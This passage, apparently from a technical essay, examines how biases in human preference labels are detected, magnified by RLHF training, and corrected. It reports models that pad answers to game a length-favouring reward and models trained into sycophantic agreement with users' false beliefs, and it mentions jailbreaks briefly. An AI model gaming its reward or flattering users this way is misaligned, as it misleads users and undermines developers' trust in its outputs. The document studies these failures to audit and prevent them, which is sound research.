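Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, report a similar result, which they call preliminary. Participants estimated test-takers' mathematics scores with the help of the average score of similar test-takers. When that average combined men and women, participants gave women lower estimates than men, even though the women had scored higher. When the average covered only the test-taker's own sex, the gap was indistinguishable from zero. The participants seem to have misunderstood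 how education and age related to scores for each sex, rather than marking women down relative to men with similar profiles.

A labelling company could run the same kind of experiment by grading a sample of pairs and telling raters how often the hedged answer was more accurate. The table shows how the two invented raters should respond if the hedged answer's chance of being more accurate is spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

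| | Hedged answer chosen | Right when choosing hedged | Right when choosing plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either rater, before the information | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| Rater who dislikes hedging, after | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| Rater with the mistaken belief, after | 50% | 75% | 75% |

The company should leave some raters uninformed for comparison, in case raters' choices change for another reason. It should also ask raters beforehand what they believe, because a rater who already has the right figure has nothing to correct. A rater who ignores the information might distrust the company's grades and still hold a mistaken belief. Bohren and colleagues add that drawing attention to a difference between groups can lead people to give it more weight, even if the difference is smaller than they had thought.

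Another method gives the decision-maker more evidence about each case. As an employer learns more about an applicant, a belief about the group's average matters less, but a dislike of the group matters just as much. With one test score per applicant, each employer in the model had a gap of 0.50 between the cutoffs for the two groups. With ten scores, the gap would fall to 0.05 for the mistaken employer but only to 0.41 for the prejudiced one. The extra evidence must be of the same kind, because an employer might consider a new kind more reliable for one group than the other. To apply this method to raters, the company could show them the results of several fact-checks of each answer instead of one.

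### A test for systematic prediction mistakes

Researchers who can't run an experiment can sometimes detect mistaken predictions in existing records. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2021) developed a test for this and applied it to New York City judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. Under the city's system, judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court.

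The test checks whether any combination of preferences and private information could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate beliefs about risk. A judge with accurate beliefs would release people below some level of risk and detain those above it. No group of released defendants should then miss court more often than a group of detained defendants would have if released. If one does, the judge has ranked the two groups' risk in the wrong order.

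This reasoning needs two assumptions.

1. Some characteristics affect the judge's beliefs about risk but not the judge's preferences. For example, a judge might be harsher towards defendants of one race, but care about a record of missed court dates only as a clue to risk. If preferences could depend on every characteristic, they could explain almost any pattern of decisions.
2. The researcher can put an upper limit on how often detained defendants would have failed to appear. Without a limit, the judge might have had excellent private reasons for every detention.

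To set the limit, Rambachan used the fact that judges are assigned to cases almost at random. If lenient judges released most defendants of a certain kind, the behavior of those defendants shows roughly how similar defendants detained by a stricter judge would have behaved if released.

The main sample has 569,256 cases from 2008 to 2013. Rambachan tested the 25 judges with the most cases, who had each heard at least 5,000. An algorithm trained on other judges' cases sorted defendants into ten levels of predicted risk. The test compared released defendants from the riskier half with detained defendants from the safer half. One version assumed that a judge's preferences were the same for every defendant, and others allowed them to vary by race, by race and age, or by race and whether the charge was a felony.

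After a correction for running many tests, five to eight of the 25 judges (20% to 32%) had made systematic prediction mistakes, depending on which of these preferences the test allowed. Their decisions responded too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants. These figures are lower bounds, so the remaining judges may have made mistakes that the test couldn't detect.

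Preference data make the second assumption unnecessary, because experts can grade rejected responses too. The rest of the test can use the earlier limits on t, the probability of being more accurate that the longer response must reach before a rater chooses it. Those limits hold if the rater's estimates are accurate.

Suppose that when a rater picks the longer response on history questions, the choice is right 45% of the time, so the threshold t is at most 0.45. When the rater picks the shorter response on biology questions, the choice is wrong 55% of the time, so t is at least 0.55. No single threshold satisfies both limits. If the rater's preference for length is the same in both subjects, the rater must be misjudging accuracy in at least one of them. But a rater who prefers long history answers and short biology answers could produce the same figures without any mistaken beliefs.

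### When an accurate shortcut passes the test

Outcome tests can detect prejudice or mistaken beliefs, but they aren't designed to detect accurate statistical discrimination. This omission is serious in courts, because a judge who uses race as an accurate clue to risk still treats similar people differently. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) therefore measured discrimination in New York bail decisions regardless of its source. They estimated that discrimination accounts for more than two-thirds of the average gap in release rates between white and Black defendants.

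A rater who uses length as an accurate clue wrongs nobody. The danger comes from training a model on the rater's choices.

Suppose raters have no time to check facts and can judge only by length. In the current pool of responses, longer ones tend to contain more correct facts because their writers took more care. The raters always pick the longer response, which is usually better. When two responses are almost equally long, each is better about half the time. These are the marginal pairs, so the raters' threshold is 0.5 and they pass the marginal outcome test. Given what they can see, no other rule would make them right more often.

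Their choices depend only on length, so a reward model trained on them learns to score length. The table shows how it would rank three responses to the same request.

| Response | Words | Correct facts | Rank by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 200 | 4 | Lowest |
| Thorough | 400 | 8 | Middle |
| Padded | 600 | 4 | Highest |

If the current pool contains only brief and thorough responses, the reward model ranks them correctly by length. But a language model trained to raise its reward can add words without adding facts. Padded responses then become common, and length is no longer a good guide to quality.

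If the raters keep choosing the longer response, their habit becomes a mistaken belief. Suppose the longer response is better in only 40% of the new pairs. Raters who still pick it every time are now wrong 60% of the time, and an outcome test on the new responses would detect this. A test on the original data could not have, because the raters were not yet making a mistake. An auditor therefore needs to repeat the test on each new generation of responses. Before training, the auditor can also use edited pairs, as described earlier, to check whether raters or the reward model favour length itself.

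### Why choices alone can't reveal values

So far, raters' instructions have given auditors a standard, such as accuracy, for measuring mistakes. Suppose instead that a user shares a poem and asks for an opinion, and a rater always prefers the more flattering reply. The rater might value kindness, or might value honesty but be swayed by flattery.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They describe a person with two components. The reward function R gives a value to each action in each situation, and represents what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. If the person's behaviour is π, then

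p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that connects them. The proof is short, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. The rater who prefers flattering replies could therefore be any of these people:

- someone who values kindness and chooses well
- someone who values honesty but is swayed by flattery
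- someone who values harshness and gets every choice backwards
- someone who wants nothing in particular and picks flattering replies out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, as scientists often do, doesn't rule out the last two, even though they seem absurd. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and some of the absurd ones contain hardly anything else. A realistic account of a person's values and biases contains more, so it is more complicated. Reversing both the values and the planner also produces an explanation about as simple as the original. This argument is less rigorous than the proof, because how simple an explanation is depends on the language used to state it.

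Watching the person in more situations doesn't necessarily help either, because each new choice can again reflect their values or their errors. If people always chose what was best for them, an observer who saw them in enough different settings could work out what they wanted.

Researchers avoid the problem by making assumptions about how people choose. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences from behaviour. Both fields usually assume that people maximise their expected reward, apart from random shocks. The Bradley-Terry model makes a similar assumption about raters, so it gives flattering replies the same reward whether raters value flattery or are merely swayed by it.

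It is more realistic to assume that people make particular kinds of mistakes. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) holds that behaviour reveals a person's preferences once the observer knows how that person errs. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) applies this idea to simulated people who hold false beliefs and give in to temptation. Its algorithm inferred their preferences, beliefs and biases together, and reached the same kinds of conclusions as human judges who saw the same behaviour.

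Assumptions about the mistakes people make have to be roughly correct. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that wrongly treating people as rational can lead to worse conclusions than ignoring their behaviour. With a correct model of people's errors, those errors provide information about what they want.

A developer might assume that raters choose closer to their real values when they have more time. If a rater switches to the honest reply after a second reading, the developer would treat the first choice as the mistake. Many people would find that reasonable, but the choices alone can't justify it, because someone could equally argue that the first reaction was sincere and the second was what the rater thought they ought to say.

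### What happens when developers pool different raters

Training usually combines choices from many people without recording why they differ. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't available to the reward model, such as a rater's income, a passing mood or the instructions for that batch of labels. In one Anthropic dataset, some raters compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on the combined data doesn't receive the criterion used for each choice.

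Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a score named after a voting rule. The Borda count of response a is

BC(a) = the average, over the other responses b, of P(a beats b)

where P(a beats b) is the share of all raters' comparisons that a wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, every pair of responses being equally likely to appear, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

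The Borda count does not directly reflect how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three equally common types of reader and three lengths of summary. The table gives each type's reward for each length, and each length's Borda count if readers always choose the summary they like more and split evenly when they like two equally.

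| Summary | Reader who wants detail | Reader who wants brevity | Reader who prefers medium length | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 42% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 67% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 42% |

The medium summary wins because two of the three types of reader prefer it in each comparison, even though it has the lowest average reward and no type likes it much. Shirali and colleagues then let readers choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities instead, which partly reflect how strongly readers prefer one summary to another. The medium summary still comes first, but it wins only 50.3% of its comparisons, against 49.8% for each of the others.

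A response's Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the data. In another example, two types of user disagree about which of two responses is better. Raising a third response's share of the pool from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the first two, even with unlimited data. An auditor who sees a reward model give medium-length answers higher scores therefore can't conclude that raters prefer them. The higher scores may come from how training combines the judgments of raters who want different things.

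### Error to remove or difference to represent

When a question has a right answer, developers have good reason to treat disagreement as error. If five raters check a sum and one gets a different result, taking the majority answer will usually improve the data. Developers can also give less weight to unreliable raters or drop items on which raters disagree.

On other questions, the minority may be right about their own needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the assistant mention the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

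Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range may mean that something unrecorded is affecting raters' choices. The model was trained on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, and it identified responses on which the two criteria conflict. Penalising those responses made it much less likely to favour replies to "jailbreaks", requests designed to get around a model's safety training.

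Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model for everyone should maximise the average reward across types of user. They show that developers can't learn that average from anonymous choices. Even a little information about raters helps, such as knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person.

Keeping a record of disagreement is safer than discarding it, but the record doesn't show whether raters disagree because some of them are mistaken. Siththaranjan and colleagues' definition of hidden context includes irrationality and differences in values. A wide range of scores could therefore come from raters who want different things, or from raters who want the same thing and often misjudge it.

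### Judgments that change from one day to the next

Raters may also disagree because some of them have no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this by comparing ratings that the same person gave to very similar items. They used two datasets, PRISM, which contains ratings of AI responses, and PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful a request is. Both use scales of about 100 points, and they counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent.

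| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar items rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 20% | 36% |
| Typical rater's own share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |

Some items in PRISM were exact repeats, and one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 44 inconsistent ratings of exact repeats and judged that in 57% of them the content gave people no basis for a stable preference. In another 32%, people seemed to have formed a view on the spot, for example about whether a neutral answer was balanced or evasive. These percentages describe the kinds of inconsistency, not how common it is, because the researchers selected cases whose scores differed by at least 15 points.

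PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the researchers used requests with the same meaning but different wording. In 17% of these comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in more technical language.

The less consistent raters in PluriHarms also judged requests to be less harmful. The 13-point difference mentioned earlier is the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of raters. The abstract presents it as the effect of removing inconsistent raters, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. The change in 18.6% of majority verdicts comes from a separate calculation that did remove highly inconsistent raters.

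Neither result shows that the consistent raters were right, since a person can consistently overestimate harm. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. They also expect raters to have fairly stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and acknowledge that inconsistency may be less common in other datasets. Most preference datasets can't be used to check this because the same person rarely rates the same response twice.

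### Raters who consistently mean something else

Showing raters the same items twice can't reveal a rater who misunderstands the instructions in the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each could repeat their own answers a month later and pass every consistency check, even though their labels measure different things.

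They suggest *differential item functioning* analysis, which test designers use to find exam questions that work differently for different groups. The designers compare people from two groups who have the same overall score. If one group is still much less likely to answer a question correctly, that question may depend on something other than the ability the exam is meant to measure.

An auditor could adapt the method to raters from two labelling companies. The overall score can come from pairs in which one response is both more informative and more supportive, because either reading of "helpful" favours that response. The auditor would then compare raters with similar scores on pairs where one response is more informative and the other more supportive. Suppose raters at one company choose the informative response in 75% of those pairs, and raters at the other choose it in 35%. Because their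 scores are similar, differences in care or skill are unlikely to explain the gap, and the two groups are probably applying different criteria.

The comparison works only if the auditor divides raters into groups that differ in their mix of readings. If raters at both companies had the same mix, the two groups would look alike. The comparison would also miss a reading shared by every rater.

Even a clear difference has two possible explanations. The groups may understand "helpful" differently, or they may understand it the same way but disagree about how much comfort matters when someone needs help. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria. If the raters interpret the word differently, clearer instructions should bring their choices closer together. If they disagree about the value of comfort, the developer has to decide whose view the model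 should follow, or whether it should behave differently for different users.

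## From a detected bias to a decision about the data

A developer who learns that raters favour headings or long answers has to decide whether the bias is worth correcting. That depends partly on how much training will magnify the bias.

### How training magnifies a small lean

Suppose responses with headings win 60% of pairs that are otherwise equal. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then looks for responses with high reward, but pays a penalty of weight β for moving away from the original model. The model that strikes the best balance gives response y to request x the probability

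π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the original model's probability and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A reward gap of Δ therefore multiplies the odds of a response by e^(Δ/β). With β = 0.1, the gap from a 60% win rate multiplies the odds by about 58. If half of the original model's responses had headings, about 98% would have them after training.

| Win rate in otherwise equal pairs | Reward gap | Share after training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
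|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 53% | 0.12 | 53% | 56% | 77% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |

With a weight of 1, the model uses headings as often as raters chose them. Smaller weights magnify the preference.

The formula assumes that the reward model fits raters' choices exactly, that headings add the same reward to every response, and that training continues until it reaches the best balance. Real training usually stops well short of that. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) reports a training run with a weight of 0.001, at which the formula would multiply the odds by e^405. The final share of responses with headings also depends on the starting share. If only 1% of the original responses had headings, the same 58-fold increase in the odds would bring the share to 37%.

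In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) measured how much training magnified a bias they had planted. They ended each response with a signature and simulated 60 annotators, whose average preference for women's names was strong enough to pick them in about 73% of otherwise equal pairs. They trained models on these choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model but is based on the same formula. The smaller model's probability of signing with a woman's name rose from 50% to 96%.

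The results with real annotators were less uniform. In the MultiPref dataset, annotators preferred the longer response in about 73% of the pairs that differed clearly in length, and the response with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, in about 73% of the pairs that differed in formatting. After training, the small model's answers grew from 289 to 385 tokens (word fragments), but the share with formatting rose only from 58% to 62%, which could be due to chance. One possible reason is that the reward can keep rising as an answer gets longer, whereas an answer either has formatting or doesn't. If 100 extra words add 0.30 to the reward, as in the invented regression earlier, each further 100 words multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 20 when β is 0.1.

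A preference for familiar wording could affect almost every answer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that annotators systematically favour familiar text, and argue that this helps explain why trained models produce less varied answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the preference remains when responses are equally correct. Suppose the reward rises by 0.1 for each unit of log-probability under the original model. With β = 0.1, training squares the original probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Two equally good answers that the model used to give 80% and 20% of the time would then appear 94% and 6% of the time.

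### When training amplifies agreement with the user

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive an exact condition for this kind of drift. Let g be 1 if a response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the user. Under the formula above, training changes the share of agreeing responses by

Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z(x)

where the covariance is taken over the original model's responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses have the higher average value of e^(r/β). If the penalty is heavy, this is nearly the same as having the higher average reward. If it is light, a few very high rewards can decide the result.

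In an invented example, a model agrees with a user's mistake half the time. Every correcting response earns a reward of 1.0. Nine in ten agreeing responses earn 0.8 and the rest earn 1.5, for an average of 0.87. With β = 1, training lowers the share of agreeing responses to 47%. With β = 0.1, it raises the share to 94%, because the model learns to give the few agreeing responses that earn 1.5.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also trace the average reward gap back to the labels. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing responses receive a higher average reward than correcting ones when the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) is positive, where P is the chance that an agreeing response beats a correcting one. Agreeing responses can therefore win more than half of all comparisons and still receive a lower average reward. For example, if the agreeing response has a 60% chance of winning in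 nine-tenths of pairs and a 1% chance in the rest, it wins 54% overall, but the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) is −0.09.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement with the user, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken belief held by the user to each. They had a model write 64 responses per question that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing responses earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

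They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on questions where agreement earned a higher reward, and less common on the others. An average over all questions would therefore hide that optimisation can increase sycophancy on some questions while reducing it on others.

Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief:

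λ = max(0, β · ln(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) among agreeing and correcting responses. In the invented example with β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.27, which returns the share of agreeing responses to 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty makes the smallest change to the trained model that stops agreement from increasing. They haven't tested it, although they cite a 2024 study in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. A developer would also need software that detects agreement and identifies false beliefs, and training might exploit that software's mistakes.

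### When good responses carry a bias

Training can also magnify a feature that raters don't care about. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee built a model whose more helpful and safer responses also tended to contain an irrelevant feature, such as the word "AI" or praise for a brand. In a survey, 20 people each saw 50 requests and picked the best and worst of four responses to each one. In 36.05% of cases, the best response contained "AI" and the worst did not, while the reverse happened in 1.31%.

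An AI judge supplied the labels for training, and its choices followed the same pattern. When it compared responses with similar content, it chose the version without the word 79% of the time, so it did not favor the word itself. But a reward model trained on its labels scored the version with the word higher in 77% of matched pairs. Further training raised the share of responses containing the word from 19% to nearly 100%. In a separate experiment, Hahm and colleagues mixed these pairs into ordinary preference data, and a 5% share was enough to cause similar magnification.

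If raters correctly chose the better responses, an outcome test would detect nothing here, because the problem lies in the responses they were offered. An auditor should therefore check that the data include both good and bad responses with each feature and without it. When Hahm and colleagues made responses with and without the word equally good, choosing the highest-scoring responses no longer made the word more common.

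The researchers created the link between quality and bias deliberately, and nobody knows how often ordinary training produces such a link. They also tried three reward models designed to resist misleading features. One did little to slow the spread of the word, and the other two slowed it but improved quality much less.

### An audit before training

A developer can plan an audit while collecting the labels, which is much easier than reconstructing the missing information later.

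1. Fix the standard and the groups. Write down what the instructions tell raters to reward, and define each kind of response before looking at the choices. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, for example, count a response as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner. An analyst who tries many definitions afterwards is likely to find one that appears to show bias.
2. Record who made each choice, when, and under which version of the instructions. It is also worth recording whether the rater wrote the request. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge answers to their own requests reward agreement more, because they may share the mistaken belief. Estimates of a person's bias are sensitive, and Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating them as personal data.
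3. Assign pairs to raters at random, give some pairs to several raters, and randomise which response appears first.
4. Have independent graders score a random sample without seeing the raters' choices. Keep the ties and close pairs.
5. Run the planned tests and correct for their number. If raters are unbiased on 20 independent features, testing each at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each feature must meet a 0.25% level. This nearly doubles the number of scores needed.

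The number of scores also depends on how small a bias the auditor wants to detect. To compare success rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the auditor needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

scored choices of each kind. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which m, the chance that the longer response is better, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The last column assumes that half the original responses are long, that β is 0.1, and that the reward model learns only the longer response's overall win rate.

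| Rater's threshold | Right when choosing the longer | Right when choosing the shorter | Scored choices of each kind | Longer response wins | Long responses after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 65% | 85% | 70 | 70% | over 99% |
| 0.40 | 70% | 80% | 290 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.45 | 72.5% | 77.5% | 1,170 | 55% | 88% |
| 0.48 | 74% | 76% | 7,350 | 52% | 69% |

Detecting the bias in the bottom row would take about 14,700 expert scores, yet that bias could make long responses noticeably more common. A developer who plans to train with a light penalty therefore has reason to look for smaller biases, or to use the close pairs on which raters disagree, because each score on those pairs is more informative.

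Real audits may need more scores than the table gives. If the longer response wins 80% of the time, a random sample must contain about 1,450 pairs to include 290 choices of the shorter response. Scoring equal numbers of each choice and taking the win rate from the full dataset takes fewer scores. Scores for the same rater's choices may also be correlated. If each rater supplies 20 of the scored choices in a group and their scores have a correlation of 0.05, the auditor could need 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many scores.

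### Testing whether working conditions matter

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strained raters may come to prefer responses that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay practical advice. This hypothesis is untested, but they propose an audit for it. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI responses.

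They make five predictions:

- Raters' preference for unconditional validation rises with their cumulative exposure to distressing material.
- Models trained on affected labels show this style most strongly when users mention trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
- Models trained with different groups of raters under different conditions differ most on those emotional requests.
- Affected models offer more validation relative to advice when users are distressed.
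- In borderline cases, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models are more likely to offer support than a formulaic refusal.

Only the first prediction is directly about raters, and testing it requires companies' private records of what each rater saw and chose over time. The other predictions are about finished models, whose warm style could also come from deliberate design or from instructions added after training.

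Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an initial study of 200 requests, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. They would collect five responses to each request from three successive versions of Tulu 3, a public model. They would first check that their measures are reliable. When software sorts responses into categories, its agreement with independent human labels must exceed 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For continuous measures, the corresponding correlation must exceed 0.7. The difference in style between emotional and neutral requests must then vary across the three versions by more than 0.3 standard deviations and remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

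A positive result would show that the measures can detect such a style, but not where it came from. Tulu 3 could have picked up the style from GPT-4o, which supplied preference ratings for it. A labelling company could test the cause more directly by giving raters the same pairs before and after distressing work, with the order assigned at random. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that controlled studies of stress would need ethical review because they could harm participants.

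### Changing the instructions or the labels

If raters read a criterion such as "helpful" in different ways, the natural remedy is clearer instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that time pressure encourages raters to rely on surface features, and that a forced choice can hide their uncertainty. A developer could therefore allow more time and add an "unsure" option, but there is little evidence that such changes produce a less biased model. In the hiring experiment described earlier, accurate information halved one gap in wage offers and widened another.

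New instructions can also add a bias. Raters told to watch out for padding may start rejecting useful detail. If the instructions change halfway through a project, the dataset will mix two standards, and a model trained on all of it will have no information about which standard produced which choice.

Relabelling can correct old choices without collecting new responses. Movva and colleagues relabelled harmful examples in LMArena's votes and report a large gain in safety with no loss of general performance. Relabelling works best when the developer can say clearly which labels are wrong, as with votes for harmful answers.

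The choice of pairs to recheck can introduce a bias even if every correction is right. Suppose the longer response is better in 500 of 1,000 pairs, and raters make random errors in a fifth of them. The longer response wins 500 times, including 100 by mistake. A developer who worries about length rechecks only those 500 wins and corrects the 100 mistakes. The longer response now wins 400 times, because nobody has corrected the 100 pairs that the shorter one won by mistake. This creates a reward gap of 0.41 against long responses, as large as the gap in the headings example.

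AI models can relabel data cheaply, but they have their own biases. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that AI judges favour longer answers, their own writing and text they can easily predict. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that some AI annotators miss harmful content while others flag too much. One model, Zephyr, labelled about 73% of offensive posts harmless. Relabelling with an AI judge could therefore replace a small human preference for longer answers with a larger one from the AI.

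### Balancing the pairs

Another option is to add pairs in which only the rejected response has the suspect feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon. They rewrote the rejected response to include it, then trained reward models to prefer the original chosen response over the rewritten one.

The reward models' average disagreement with people across five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the correction, the models had favored lists about as much as people did and sycophancy slightly less, so the extra pairs overcorrected them.

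A developer should measure the direction of a bias before adding pairs to oppose it. Removing pairs until long and short responses win equally often can also bias the model. If long responses are better in 70% of the pairs, forcing their win rate to 50% teaches the model to undervalue them.

### Reweighting raters and correcting the reward

Developers can instead leave the labels alone and change how training uses them. Ferrara and colleagues compared several ways to do this on MultiPref. One gives more weight to raters whose choices the model fits poorly. A length penalty lowers the reward for longer answers. Their own method, bias-adjusted DPO, estimates each rater's bias and removes it from the reward.

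The table shows their results for the smaller model. The last column shows how much more accurately the model's implied rewards predict raters' choices when responses differ clearly in length than when they don't. A value well above zero suggests the model has learned the raters' preference for length.

| Training method | Average answer, in tokens | Accuracy gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
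| Original model | 289 | not reported |
| Ordinary DPO | 385 | 13 |
| Reweighted raters | 390 | 12 |
| Length penalty | 311 | −4 |
| Bias-adjusted DPO | 335 | 0 |

Reweighting removed only 4% to 18% of the planted biases, because it addresses disagreement between raters and these raters mostly shared the preference. It can help when a few raters differ from the rest, but it can also add a bias if the raters who receive more weight have an unusual preference. Dropping inconsistent raters has a similar risk, since they may judge differently from the others.

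The length penalty removed most of the added words, but it overcorrected. The negative gap means that the model had begun to favor the shorter response on pairs that differed in length. At the strength its inventors recommend, the penalty cut answers to 138 tokens and raised the share with Markdown formatting to 70%. Training had apparently reinforced another feature that raters liked.

Bias-adjusted DPO adds a number θ to the Bradley-Terry model for each rater. If only response A has the feature, such as being the longer one, the chance that rater k picks it is

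P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A) − θₖ))

The method removed 81% to 95% of the planted biases and about half of the added length, without moving the model further from the original than ordinary DPO did. It corrects only for the features a developer names.

The method also can't determine from the labels alone whether a preference that all raters share is a bias. Adding 0.5 to the reward of every long response and subtracting 0.5 from every rater's θ leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The labels show which raters prefer length more than others do, but not how much of their shared preference exists because longer answers are better. By default, the method aims to keep the feature as common as it was in the original model's responses, which preserves any bias that model already had and may discard a real improvement.

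Ferrara and colleagues suggest settling the question with a small set of judgments from people known to be unbiased. The independently scored sample from an audit could be that set. In the earlier example, raters rewarded completeness and ignored length, yet longer responses still had a reward lead of 0.49. Subtracting that lead would have taught the model to leave useful things out. The scored sample would have shown that no correction was needed.
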